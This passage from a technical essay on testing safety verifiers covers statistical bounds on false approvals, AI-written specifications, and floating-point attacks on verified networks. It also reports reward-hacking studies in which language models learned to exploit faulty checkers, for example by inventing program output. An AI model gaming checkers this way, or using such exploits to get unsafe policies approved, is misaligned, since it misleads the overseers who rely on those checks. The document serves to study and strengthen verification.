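ACT's result may be correct. Ladner and colleagues don't call it wrong, and ACT's developers say their tool checks its bounds against sample runs of the network to detect unsoundness. But the benchmark can't establish whether the result is correct, and according to its description, it may not reveal soundness problems. ACT did not enter that year's SoundnessBench, which had no transformers anyway. Running ACT on the original SoundnessBench's transformer instances with planted violations would be a much better test.

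### Shrinking a failing case

When the diagnosis points to the verifier, its developers still have to find the bug, and a failing case with thousands of neurons gives them few clues. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) addresses this with delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies an input and keeps each change after which the bug still occurs.

DelBugV starts with a network and a property on which two verifiers disagree. Running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which verifier is wrong, and the other becomes the reference. DelBugV then simplifies the network and runs both verifiers again. It keeps the smaller network if they still give opposite verdicts, or if the faulty verifier returns an invalid counterexample. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries a different simplification. It stops when no simplification works or time runs out.

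Most of the simplification comes from removing ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. DelBugV checks which of the two each ReLU in a layer does on the counterexample and makes it do the same on every input. The layer then performs only linear arithmetic, so DelBugV can merge it with the next layer.

By default, it first tries this on convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, and then on ordinary layers, working back from the output. Last, it merges pairs of neurons. If both are active on the counterexample, it averages their incoming weights and adjusts the outgoing ones to keep the next layer's inputs about the same. If only one is active, it deletes the inactive one.

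Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements among four verifiers from the 2021 competition. It removed 96.8 per cent of the neurons on average and at least 95 per cent in every case. One network shrank from 1,306 neurons to 11. Six of the 13 had no hidden layers left, so the verifiers were disagreeing about a linear function, whose range a person can work out by hand. A bug that still appears in such a simple case may well lie in something basic, such as how the verifier reads the property. Eleven of the 13 networks came from one family, used for avoiding aircraft collisions, so other types of network may not shrink as well.

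The verifiers could also swap roles during the process, with the faulty one answering correctly and the reference answering wrongly. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each change is small, and they suggest using several reference verifiers that must agree.

The rejection test allows a simpler safeguard because the testers already know a violation. After each simplification, they can run the smaller network on the known harmful input and keep the change if the network still breaks the property and the verifier still returns "verified". They need no second verifier, so no swap can occur. DelBugV's single-verifier mode covers only invalid counterexamples, and Elsaleh and Katz did not test this variant. It seems a natural fit, though, because the simplifications are designed to preserve the network's behaviour on exactly that input.

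Testers can shorten the run as well as simplify the policy. Suppose the tank verifier searches only six steps, and the testers raise the starting temperature one degree at a time. The verifier approves "always heat" from 80 and 81 degrees but rejects it from 82. The water first reaches the limit at step 7 when it starts at 81 degrees and at step 6 when it starts at 82, which points directly to the search depth as the cause of the wrong approvals.

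### Repairing the fault and testing again

The quickest repair, making the failing case pass, is often inadequate. Suppose a verifier checks only eight steps and so approves the 98-degree thermostat, which overheats at step 10. If a developer raises the limit to ten, the verifier will reject that thermostat but still approve a policy that follows the 90-degree rule for 20 steps and then heats without stopping. A proper repair makes the verifier continue until the temperatures repeat, and return "unknown" if it has to stop sooner.

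The original suite can't distinguish the two repairs if all its unsafe thermostats overheat by step 10. Testers therefore need new unsafe policies after every fix. Some should share the suspected cause, for example by overheating at step 15, 50 or 1,000. Others should be built by a different method, in case the fix introduced a new fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates still failed on a new kind of damage. The old failing case should stay in the suite so that testers notice if the bug returns.

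Developers who can see every test policy may tune the verifier to those policies, even unintentionally. The competition limits this through timing. Brix and colleagues report that in 2023, teams chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. Testers of a safety verifier can publish the program that generates their policies and keep its random seeds secret. Zhou and colleagues note that when violations are planted, the test's builders can withhold the counterexamples from developers.

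When a hidden policy exposes a false approval, the developers need to see the policy to find the bug. The testers then move it to the open part of the suite and build a new hidden policy to replace it. Verdicts also leak information about the hidden policies. A developer who sees the hidden score for each version submitted can keep adjusting the verifier until the score is perfect, so the testers should limit and record submissions.

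The easiest way to stop a verifier's false approvals is to make it return "unknown" more often, so the retest has to include known-safe policies to check that the verifier still approves them. Some of these policies should be new.

Including safe policies also keeps developers from treating every test case as unsafe. The competition's 2025 edition of SoundnessBench had no safe cases, but the 2026 edition seems to have restored them, because five tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances.

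**Rerunning after a change.** A change can cause trouble even in a part of the verifier that has nothing to do with proofs. The developer of Agate, the tool with 955 faulty results in the 2026 competition, attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that formats counterexamples, and has since expanded the tool's own tests to catch such errors. How much of the rejection test the testers have to repeat depends on what changed:

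| What changed | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Verifier code, settings, solver or library | Keep the labels and rerun the whole suite |
| World model | Replay every policy, correct the labels, then rerun the suite |
| Specification | Check every stored run against the new text, correct the labels, then rerun the suite |
| Candidate policy only | Check whether it uses anything the suite lacks, and add policies if so |

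The last row matters because an earlier pass is poor evidence about a candidate with a layer type missing from the suite, as the average-pooling bug showed.

**Retiring easy policies.** Hidden violations become easy to find sooner for some verifiers than for others. In the 2026 edition of SoundnessBench, SuperSimple's basic search found none of the violations, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. A policy may therefore be too easy for one tool but still a useful test of another, so testers should count easy and hard policies separately for each tool.

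Reworking an old policy takes less effort than building a new one, but it doesn't always produce a harder test. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. On the 2026 benchmark made this way, SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 instances that the best tools proved, but it found violations in all 24 that they falsified. This makes sense because the rewritten network still violates the property for the same inputs. Relusplitter therefore looks useful for making known-safe policies harder to prove safe, but tests on unsafe policies need violations that are harder to find.

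### When an AI writes the specification

If the specification is at fault, someone has to rewrite it, possibly an AI model. A model that can see the program's code may simply describe what the code does. For the "always heat" policy, it could write "the heater is on at every step". The policy satisfies this specification because any program satisfies an accurate description of itself, bugs included. A proof that the policy meets such a tautological specification is no evidence of safety.

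In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) describe a safeguard against this. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out the actions an AI agent requests. Their proof covers any action the agent might request and is meant to show that the framework never performs a forbidden one. Under the rules, an agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Two Claude models wrote the formal specification, the model of the framework and the proof.

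The step that writes the safety property sees only a description of the interface and a template for the property, together called R, and not the framework's code. The property P can therefore depend only on R and the language model's weights θ. Moon and Varshney write this as MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0, where MI is mutual information and I is the implementation. Later steps see the code but must use the property as written. If a proof fails, the repair step may edit only the proof file, so it can't change the property to make the proof succeed.

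The equation is correct, but information about the code can still enter through R or θ. Earlier steps in the same pipeline read the code to write the interface description. The models may also have seen PocketFlow in training, since it dates from 2024.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two programs, with and without the barrier. For the first program, an agent that reads files, the two specifications were nearly the same. The one written without the barrier contained traces of the code, such as comments citing particular lines, but it was not tautological. This pair of runs therefore doesn't show that the barrier prevented anything.

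The second program retrieves documents before it answers, and the template had no field for the actions that mattered. With the barrier, the model recorded those actions in a similar field, so the safety rule applied to them. Without it, the model detected the mismatch and left the field empty, so the rule held only because there were no recorded actions to check. The barrier helped here, but with a different problem from the one it was built for, and this result comes from only one program.

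All four runs passed the pipeline's three checks on specification quality. The formal text had to be valid, the proof had to fail when most of its content was removed, and it had to fail when a model inserted a plausible error. The last two checks changed only the proof file, and neither tested whether each safety rule had anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this gap and propose an extra check that each rule applies to something.

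A rejection test should expose the same gap. Testers would remove a safeguard so that the retrieval program performs a forbidden action, then submit this version to the same pipeline. If the field stays empty, the verifier will approve the unsafe version. Moon and Varshney treat the empty field as a gap in the specification. Under the diagnosis above, the fault would be in the model, because the forbidden action never appears in the replay. That diagnosis seems more useful, since rewriting the rule would not help until the model records the action.

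### What a test report should state

The competition's results show how a summary can hide the most important number. On the 2026 edition of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. The published table doesn't say whether these were false approvals or invalid counterexamples, although only a false approval would mean that the tool had certified something unsafe. A report on a rejection test should give enough detail to avoid this problem:

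- The exact versions of the world model, the specification, the verifier and the software it depends on, with the settings, hardware and time limits. The competition reports already identify the version of the code for most tools.
- The pass rule, and the date on which the testers fixed it.
- How the testers built each group of policies, the evidence for the labels, and any labels they changed or dropped after seeing a verdict.
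- The number of policies in each group that the verifier approved, falsified, left unknown or could not load. False approvals and invalid counterexamples need separate counts.
- Whether each rejection came from a quick search or from the proof engine, if the verifier records this.
- Every false approval found so far, including those since repaired, with its diagnosis and the fresh policies used to test the repair.
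- How many of the policies the developers had seen, and how many times anyone had run the hidden ones.
- Any connection between the people who built the test and the people who built the verifier.

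## How much confidence a pass gives

A single failure of the rejection test shows that the set-up is unsound, however many other policies the verifier judged correctly. The set-up fails if, for example, the verifier marks "always heat" as verified when the testers have confirmed that this policy breaks the specification in the world model.

Passing is weaker evidence, because for any finite suite, some faulty tank verifier will pass it. Each unsafe policy in the suite breaks the specification at some step, and N is the latest of these steps. A verifier that checks only the first N steps will reject every unsafe policy in the suite and approve every safe one. But it will also approve a policy that follows the 90-degree rule for N steps and then heats without stopping. Adding a policy that fails later raises N, but a verifier that checks only up to the new N will still pass the suite and have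 the same fault.

Software reliability theory has the same asymmetry. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the lowest probability of a failure-free future that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. If the software has never failed, this probability stays above zero however long the future period, because the software may have no faults. After a single failure, the probability falls towards zero as the period gets longer.

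### An upper bound on the false-approval rate

Suppose the verifier wrongly approves a fraction p of the unsafe policies in some population. If the testers draw n of these policies independently, the chance that the verifier approves none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the testers believed beforehand. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

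| Unsafe policies rejected, none approved | Upper bound on the false-approval rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 206 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The row for 32 matches the number of faulty wallets in Bugrara's spot check. Even if the prover had cleanly rejected all 32, it could still miss one faulty wallet in 12. The evidence is weaker than that because Bugrara chose the bugs by hand and counted timeouts as catches.

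The 95 per cent level is only a convention. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) describes a measure called assurance, which sets the confidence equal to the reliability. By this measure, if a verifier rejects all 32 unsafe policies in a test, the testers can be about 92 per cent confident that it rejects at least about 92 per cent of unsafe policies.

Engineers use the same reasoning to certify equipment and call it zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula above would require 22, so the smaller number must depend on extra assumptions about how the equipment fails. Testers of a verifier rarely have grounds for such assumptions about its bugs, so they should probably use 22.

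Verdicts of "unknown" don't count towards n. PyRAT neither approved nor falsified any of its 186 planted instances in SoundnessBench, so counting them would give it a bound of 1.6 per cent, which would mostly reflect how often it fails to reach a verdict in 100 seconds.

### When the test policies are too alike

The formula assumes that the testers draw policies independently from the population they care about. Both parts of this assumption are hard to satisfy.

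*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that, for ordinary software, each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in real use. For a safety verifier, the matching population is the unsafe policies that developers will submit, and nobody has a list of those. If the suite is deliberately harder than real submissions, the verifier's false-approval rate in real use is probably below the bound, but if the suite consists of crude mutants, that rate could be well above it.

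Tests are not independent when the verdict on one policy largely determines the verdict on another, as with "always heat" and "heat below 99" in the tank. A thousand near-identical mutants may provide little more evidence than one test, but the formula would still give a bound of 0.3 per cent.

SoundnessBench's 206 planted violations come from 25 networks, with up to ten in each. Zhou and colleagues found that false approvals cluster by network, as Marabou's did. If the verdict depended entirely on the network, a clean result would amount to 25 independent tests, and the bound would rise from 1.4 to 11 per cent. If it depended only on the architecture, there would be nine tests and a bound of 28 per cent. The correct bound is presumably between 1.4 and 28 per cent, so testers should report the number of distinct networks or designs along with the number of policies.

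Even a small doubt about independence can matter in a very long series of tests. If n tests are independent, a verifier with error rate x passes them all with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. If the tests all succeed or fail together, it passes with probability 1 − x, however large n is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proves that an assessor who allows for this kind of dependence, and always assumes the worst case, can end up with almost no confidence in a bound on the error rate, even after endless clean tests. Few assessors would reason so cautiously, but the result does show that 30,000 policies from one mutation tool are not enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

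Developers can also weaken the assumption by tuning the verifier. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers systems that their makers have already calibrated to pass the test. For a verifier tuned this way, only the hidden policies should count towards n.

### The chance that the set-up is broken

The bound treats the verifier as something that makes mistakes at a steady rate. But a verifier with correct code makes no false approvals at all, and the testers may care most about whether theirs is in that condition. Bayes' rule gives an answer if they can supply two numbers. One is b, the probability before the test that the set-up is broken. The other is q, the probability that a broken set-up would pass anyway. Assuming that a working set-up always passes,

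P(broken, given a pass) = bq / (bq + 1 − b)

Suppose b, the probability before the test that the set-up is broken, is 20 per cent. If q, the chance that a broken set-up would pass, is 30 per cent, a pass lowers the probability that the set-up is broken to 0.06/0.86, or about 7 per cent. If q is 90 per cent, a pass lowers it only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18 per cent, and the testers have learned almost nothing. The number of policies in the suite doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if adding policies lowers q.

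*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) applies a similar calculation to ordinary programs. Bertolino and Strigini define testability as the probability that a program fails under test if it contains at least one fault, which corresponds to 1 − q here. They argue that the resulting probability of correctness is more useful than a classical confidence level. They also warn that rewriting a complex program so that its faults show up more often can make it less trustworthy even after it passes its tests, presumably because any remaining faults will cause more failures in use. Adding harder policies to a suite avoids this problem because it doesn't change the verifier.

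The Bayesian result is also more informative about long-term use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) splits the probability of a failure into the chance that the software is faulty and the chance that faulty software fails. Suppose a pass leaves a 7 per cent chance that the set-up is broken, and a broken set-up that has passed would approve one unsafe policy in ten. The chance that the set-up approves the next unsafe policy is 0.7 per cent, and there is at least a 93 per cent chance that it never approves one, no matter how many it checks. The classical bound can't support a statement like that, because a verifier with a false-approval rate of 1.4 per cent would almost certainly approve at least one of the next 1,000 unsafe policies.

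The weakness of this method is the prior, b. Three of the four neural network verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested had a soundness bug, so 20 per cent may be too low for a new tool. With b at 50 per cent and q at 30 per cent, a pass leaves a 23 per cent chance that the set-up is broken. Testers can show the result for several priors and let readers choose.

A single value of q can also mislead when the suite can detect some faults but not others. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 10 per cent chance of a verifier bug and a 10 per cent chance of a fault in the world model. The suite would miss the bug 30 per cent of the time, and if it was labelled by replay in that world model, it would always miss the model fault. A pass then lowers the total only to 14 per cent, and the model fault accounts for about three quarters of that.

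### Planting faults in the verifier

The testers can estimate q by making copies of the verifier, planting one fault in each, and running the suite on every copy. The estimate is the share of faulty copies that pass. This is mutation testing again, with the verifier as the program and the suite of policies as its tests.

For the tank, the testers could plant five faults, search limits that make the verifier return "verified" after 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The latest violation in the first suite comes at step 11, so the suite catches the limits of 5 and 10 but misses the other three, and q is 60 per cent. With a 20 per cent prior, a pass would lower the chance of a broken verifier only to 13 per cent. Adding the policy that overheats at step 1,004 catches all five faults, but q isn't therefore zero, because the testers chose that policy after seeing the faults. They need to plant new ones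 to estimate q fairly.

The estimate of q is also rough when the number of faults is small. If 6 of 20 faulty copies pass, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 54 per cent. If the prior chance that the set-up is broken is 20 per cent, the chance given a pass could be from 3 to 12 per cent.

The choice of faults matters at least as much as the number. Testers can reproduce bugs from other verifiers, such as the average-pooling bug, and plant faults in the file loader and the specification. They should leave out changes that only make the verifier slower or more cautious, since these are harmless, like equivalent mutants.

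Zhou and colleagues did a version of this in an appendix. They planted two kinds of fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, then ran both tools on four small convolutional networks with 36 planted violations between them. In one experiment, they shrank the input range and the bounds computed inside the network by a chosen percentage. The other experiment used the way these tools split a hard problem into smaller pieces and try to prove each one. The modified tools threw away a random share of the new pieces at every round. For each network, Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest fault that produced a false approval:

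| Planted fault | Size at the first false approval | Size at which the tool approved every planted instance |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds wrongly shrunk | 26 to 50% | 31 to 75% |
| Pieces of the search thrown away | 38 to 45% | 40 to 46% |

Zhou and colleagues present this as evidence that the benchmark works, which is fair for large faults. But it also means a verifier whose bounds were 20 per cent too narrow would have passed on all four networks, and a real bug of that size would be serious. They used only one of the benchmark's nine architectures, so the full set might reveal smaller faults.

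The misses seem to have happened because the tools didn't finish. Every planted violation lies within 2 per cent of the edge of its box, so a fault that shrinks the box by 5 per cent leaves the violation outside the region that the verifier examines. A completed proof attempt would then probably have returned "verified", but no false approval appeared until the shrinkage reached 26 per cent. Even without a planted fault, the same two tools had neither proved nor falsified any planted instance on these networks, so they were probably running out of time.

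The results for discarded pieces fit this explanation. If a verifier drops 5 per cent of the pieces in each round, it has about a 64 per cent chance of losing the piece with the violation within 20 rounds. But each split turns one piece into two, so the list of unfinished pieces keeps growing, and the verifier can finish and return a wrong verdict only if it drops nearly half of them in each round.

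For a rejection test, this suggests using unsafe policies small enough for a faulty verifier to "prove" safe within the time limit, and setting a longer limit than in everyday use. If the verifier always times out on a suite, q is close to 100 per cent, however well the testers have hidden the violations.

### Choosing from many proposals

Even a verifier with a low false-approval rate can approve many unsafe policies relative to safe ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 policies, of which 50 are safe. The verifier approves 80 per cent of the safe ones and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. On average, it approves 40 safe policies and 9.5 unsafe ones, so about 19 per cent of the approved policies are unsafe. If 950 of the 1,000 had been safe, the figure would be under 0.1 per cent.

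Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula while studying language models that generate many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the rate at which the checker accepts correct ones, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Generating more candidates can't raise this ceiling. It only makes it more likely that the checker accepts something. For the 1,000 proposals, the ceiling is 0.04/0.0495, or 81 per cent. Suppose a developer generates several proposals of the same quality and deploys one that the verifier approves:

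| Proposals generated | Nothing approved | Deploys a safe policy | Deploys an unsafe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 80% | 19% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but the danger grows because the developer keeps trying until a policy passes. A person who adjusts a policy after each rejection and resubmits it is doing much the same thing. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated sampling can't overcome a checker's false approvals, whatever the computing budget. When they penalized wrong accepted answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

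By the same calculation, if only 50 in 1,000 proposals are safe, keeping unsafe policies to 1 per cent of approvals requires a false-approval rate below about 1 in 2,350. Supporting that rate with the 95 per cent bound would take about 7,000 independent rejections. A clean result on 300 policies can't rule out the 19 per cent unsafe share of approvals in the example. Where most proposals are unsafe, improving them or screening them first with other evidence probably takes less work than enlarging the suite that much.

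The example also assumes that f stays the same whoever writes the proposals, which may not be true. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers in language model training, describes one checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. Iyengar also found that false acceptances of faulty programs became more common as the models writing them improved. A rate measured on crude unsafe policies may therefore underestimate the rate for policies from a capable developer or AI.

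Verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote can even increase the share of approved policies that are unsafe. Suppose 2 per cent of unsafe policies are deceptive, and each verifier approves a deceptive policy 60 per cent of the time and never approves any other unsafe one. Of the 1,000 proposals from before, a single verifier approves on average 40 safe ones and 11.4 unsafe ones, so 22 per cent of the policies it approves are unsafe. A majority vote among a very large number of such verifiers approves all 50 safe policies but also all 19 deceptive ones, which raises the unsafe share to 28 per cent.

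According to Iyengar, the vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies wrong approvals by a larger factor than correct ones. Here it multiplies wrong approvals by 1.67 and correct ones by 1.25, so the ceiling falls. Requiring every verifier to approve would avoid this, but it would also reject more safe policies.

### Candidates trained against the verifier

A developer could also train a policy with the verifier's approval as its reward. The resulting policy would be far from a random draw, because training favours whatever the verifier approves, including unsafe behaviour it approves by mistake. The best evidence about the effects of such training comes from language models rewarded by answer-checking programs like those Ray studied.

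Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A correct checker for these sums is easy to write, so they could plant errors in a copy of it and still track the true score. With random errors, training mostly took longer but ended at a similar level. Systematic false approvals did much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-approval rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so further training did little to improve the model.

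Another version accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model ended up getting 85.6 per cent of sums correct with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but when the word was "python" it wrote Python-like code and made up the output.

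The checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to how the trained models would perform. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models trained on it did worse, probably because it pushed them to err in the same direction every time. A rejection test that measures a verifier's error rate beforehand has the same limitation if somebody then trains a policy against that verifier.

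A model can learn to exploit a verifier's error only if it produces the triggering behaviour often enough to be rewarded for it, so some errors go unexploited. Egashira and colleagues found that phrases that were rare at the start of training and appeared with wrong answers became even rarer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of incomplete software tests in which the share of false approvals didn't grow over 800 training steps. But in another study they cover, 5 of 10 training runs with an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

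These results may not carry over directly. Like Ray's, these checkers grade only single answers. A sound verifier gives no false approvals that training could exploit, and a verifier that takes minutes per verdict would make training very slow. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used models from one family, Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi suspect that checks on a fixed set of answers understate the risk, but they note that nobody has directly measured this during training. The mechanism still seems likely to apply wherever a verifier has a bug that a policy can learn to trigger.

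Repairs made during training have had mixed success. In one study, retraining an AI judge on the tricks that models had found cut the average number of false approvals per run from 655 to 42. A fresh search then found new tricks that fooled the retrained judge between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on some of the training steps. Using it every tenth step was enough to get past the plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct work.

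The simplest precaution is to keep the verifier's verdicts out of training. If that isn't possible, the testers need unsafe policies from the training run itself. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For the tank, the testers would save the policies that the verifier approved during training, run them in a separate simulator, and count how many let it overheat.

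## What a pass cannot show, and which other checks are needed

Suppose the engineers who modelled the tank got one number wrong. The real heater adds 6 degrees per step, but in the model W it adds 3. The verifier has no bugs, it loads the right files, and the specification S correctly requires the temperature to stay below 100.

| Policy | What happens in W | Verdict | What happens in the real tank |
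|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | Reaches 101 degrees at step 7 | Falsified | Reaches 104 at step 4 |
| Heat below 99 | Reaches 101 at step 7 | Falsified | Reaches 104 at step 4 |
| Heat below 98 | Reaches 100 at step 10 | Falsified | Reaches 102 at step 5 |
| Heat below 97 | Peaks at 99 | Verified | Reaches 102 at step 5 |
| Heat below 95 | Peaks at 97 | Verified | Reaches 100 at step 6 |
| Heat below 90 (the candidate) | Peaks at 92 | Verified | Peaks at 94 |

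The verifier rejects the first three policies, which overheat the real tank even sooner than the modelled one. But it approves the 97-degree and 95-degree thermostats, and both are dangerous. Under the 95-degree thermostat, the real temperature goes 80, 86, 92, 98, 96, 94 and then 100.

A rejection test can't reveal this if its labels come from replay in W. Testers who replay the 95-degree thermostat see a peak of 97 and label the policy safe, so they count the verifier's approval as correct. The 97-degree thermostat was one of the known-safe policies in the first suite. Adding thousands of mutants wouldn't help, because the same wrong number would affect all their labels.

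The testers need a label from outside the model, such as a maintenance record of a tank that overheated under a 95-degree thermostat. A record of a tank that overheated with the heater stuck on would not help, because "always heat" fails with either heater. The only thermostats that are safe in W but unsafe in reality are those set to 95, 96 or 97 degrees. Near misses and borderline accidents are therefore worth collecting along with disasters.

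The candidate is safe in both tanks, so the verifier's approval was correct, but only because the candidate had enough margin to stay safe despite an error that nobody knew about.

### Why a wrong model can favour bad policies

A developer who uses a wrong model to choose between policies can also pick the worse one. If the operator wants the water as hot as possible without reaching 100, the 95-degree thermostat looks better than the 90-degree one in W, but it is worse in the real tank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that reversals like this are almost unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough.

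The paper scores a policy π by J(π), the total reward it can expect. Each further step into the future multiplies the reward by γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. A model W is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_W(π′) > J_W(π)

This means that π is really the better policy, but π′ scores higher in the model.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every policy that has nearly the same action probabilities. On such a set, W is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the correct order or every policy gets the same score, either in the model or in reality.

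The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the real score and lowers the score in the model, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, the two scores always rise and fall together. The hard part is proving that the two scores must then rank policies identically.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies with close to the best possible score, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The reversals are therefore not limited to terrible policies that nobody would deploy.

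Many reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a relaxed definition. A model is ε-exploitable if both gaps in the definition are larger than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured by total variation distance. This is 0 if the predicted and real probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is no greater than

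H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε is 1, the most that a single step can be worth, and δ is 0.01, then H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H only to 101. The paper proves that the formula is tight, so ε and δ alone can't guarantee a longer horizon.

The formula provides little assurance for the tank. W predicts one exact temperature after each heating step and the real heater produces another, so the two never match and δ is 1. With ε at 1, H is two steps. The result would be the same if the real heater added 4 degrees instead of 6, because total variation distance ignores how far apart the two temperatures are.

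The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it proves that a reversal exists but not that training would find it. For a finite list of policies, such as a test suite, nobody has found simple conditions that determine when a model can avoid exploitation.

The theorem also concerns rankings, while a verifier only decides whether each policy meets the specification. A model can rank safe policies in the wrong order without causing a false approval, so the theorem applies to verifiers only by analogy. Still, it is a good reason to include unsafe policies that perform well in W in the test, and not to treat a policy's high score in W as evidence that W is accurate for that policy.

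### The verified network and the deployed one

An approval can also fail to carry over when the policy that runs differs from the one that was verified. Neural network verifiers normally prove properties of a network as a mathematical function, with exact arithmetic. Computers run the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order and precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ in 32 bits.

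Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit this difference. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter the network's answer. Then they used the verifier to find the changed image that came closest to altering the answer, and added tiny random adjustments to that image until the running network answered wrongly. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, across two image collections and five ways of computing the network's convolutions.

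These failures were all close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, but Jia and Rinard warned that a wider safety margin would guarantee nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later built networks that fail on almost every input when they run on the wrong kind of system.

They started with a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result of that sum determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version got 98.11 per cent of the test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Other versions respond to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software and how many images the computer processes together. With the same graphics processor and software, one version got nearly every image wrong when it processed them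 one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based networks, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. Each configuration also missed a precision-based network built to fail at a precision the verifier didn't use.

Nine of the ten configurations used 64-bit arithmetic, so they were given the version of the network that fails in 32-bit arithmetic. Their approvals were mathematically correct, because in exact arithmetic the sum is 1 and the network works normally. But someone who runs the network in 32 bits can't rely on those approvals.

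The result for the hardest order-based network is less worrying, because none of the eight environments in the study triggered its bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect this behaviour anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use. That requirement seems right for a network that will run on unknown machines, but too strict for a controller whose hardware and software never change.

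This is one of the four faults described earlier, checking the wrong policy, even though the verifier opened the right file. A rejection test can expose it if the testers label policies by running them with the same hardware, software and batch size as in deployment. They could also include a few networks like these in the suite.

Szász and colleagues show that a simple method, which tracks a range for every number in the network, is sound for the deployed version if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that version. They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. The method requires a deployment that computes everything the same way each time, so developers should decide how the policy will run before they try to verify it.

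### Dickson and Ammann on guarantees about models

The gap between model and world is also central to a dispute about guaranteed-safe AI. Andrew Dickson argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

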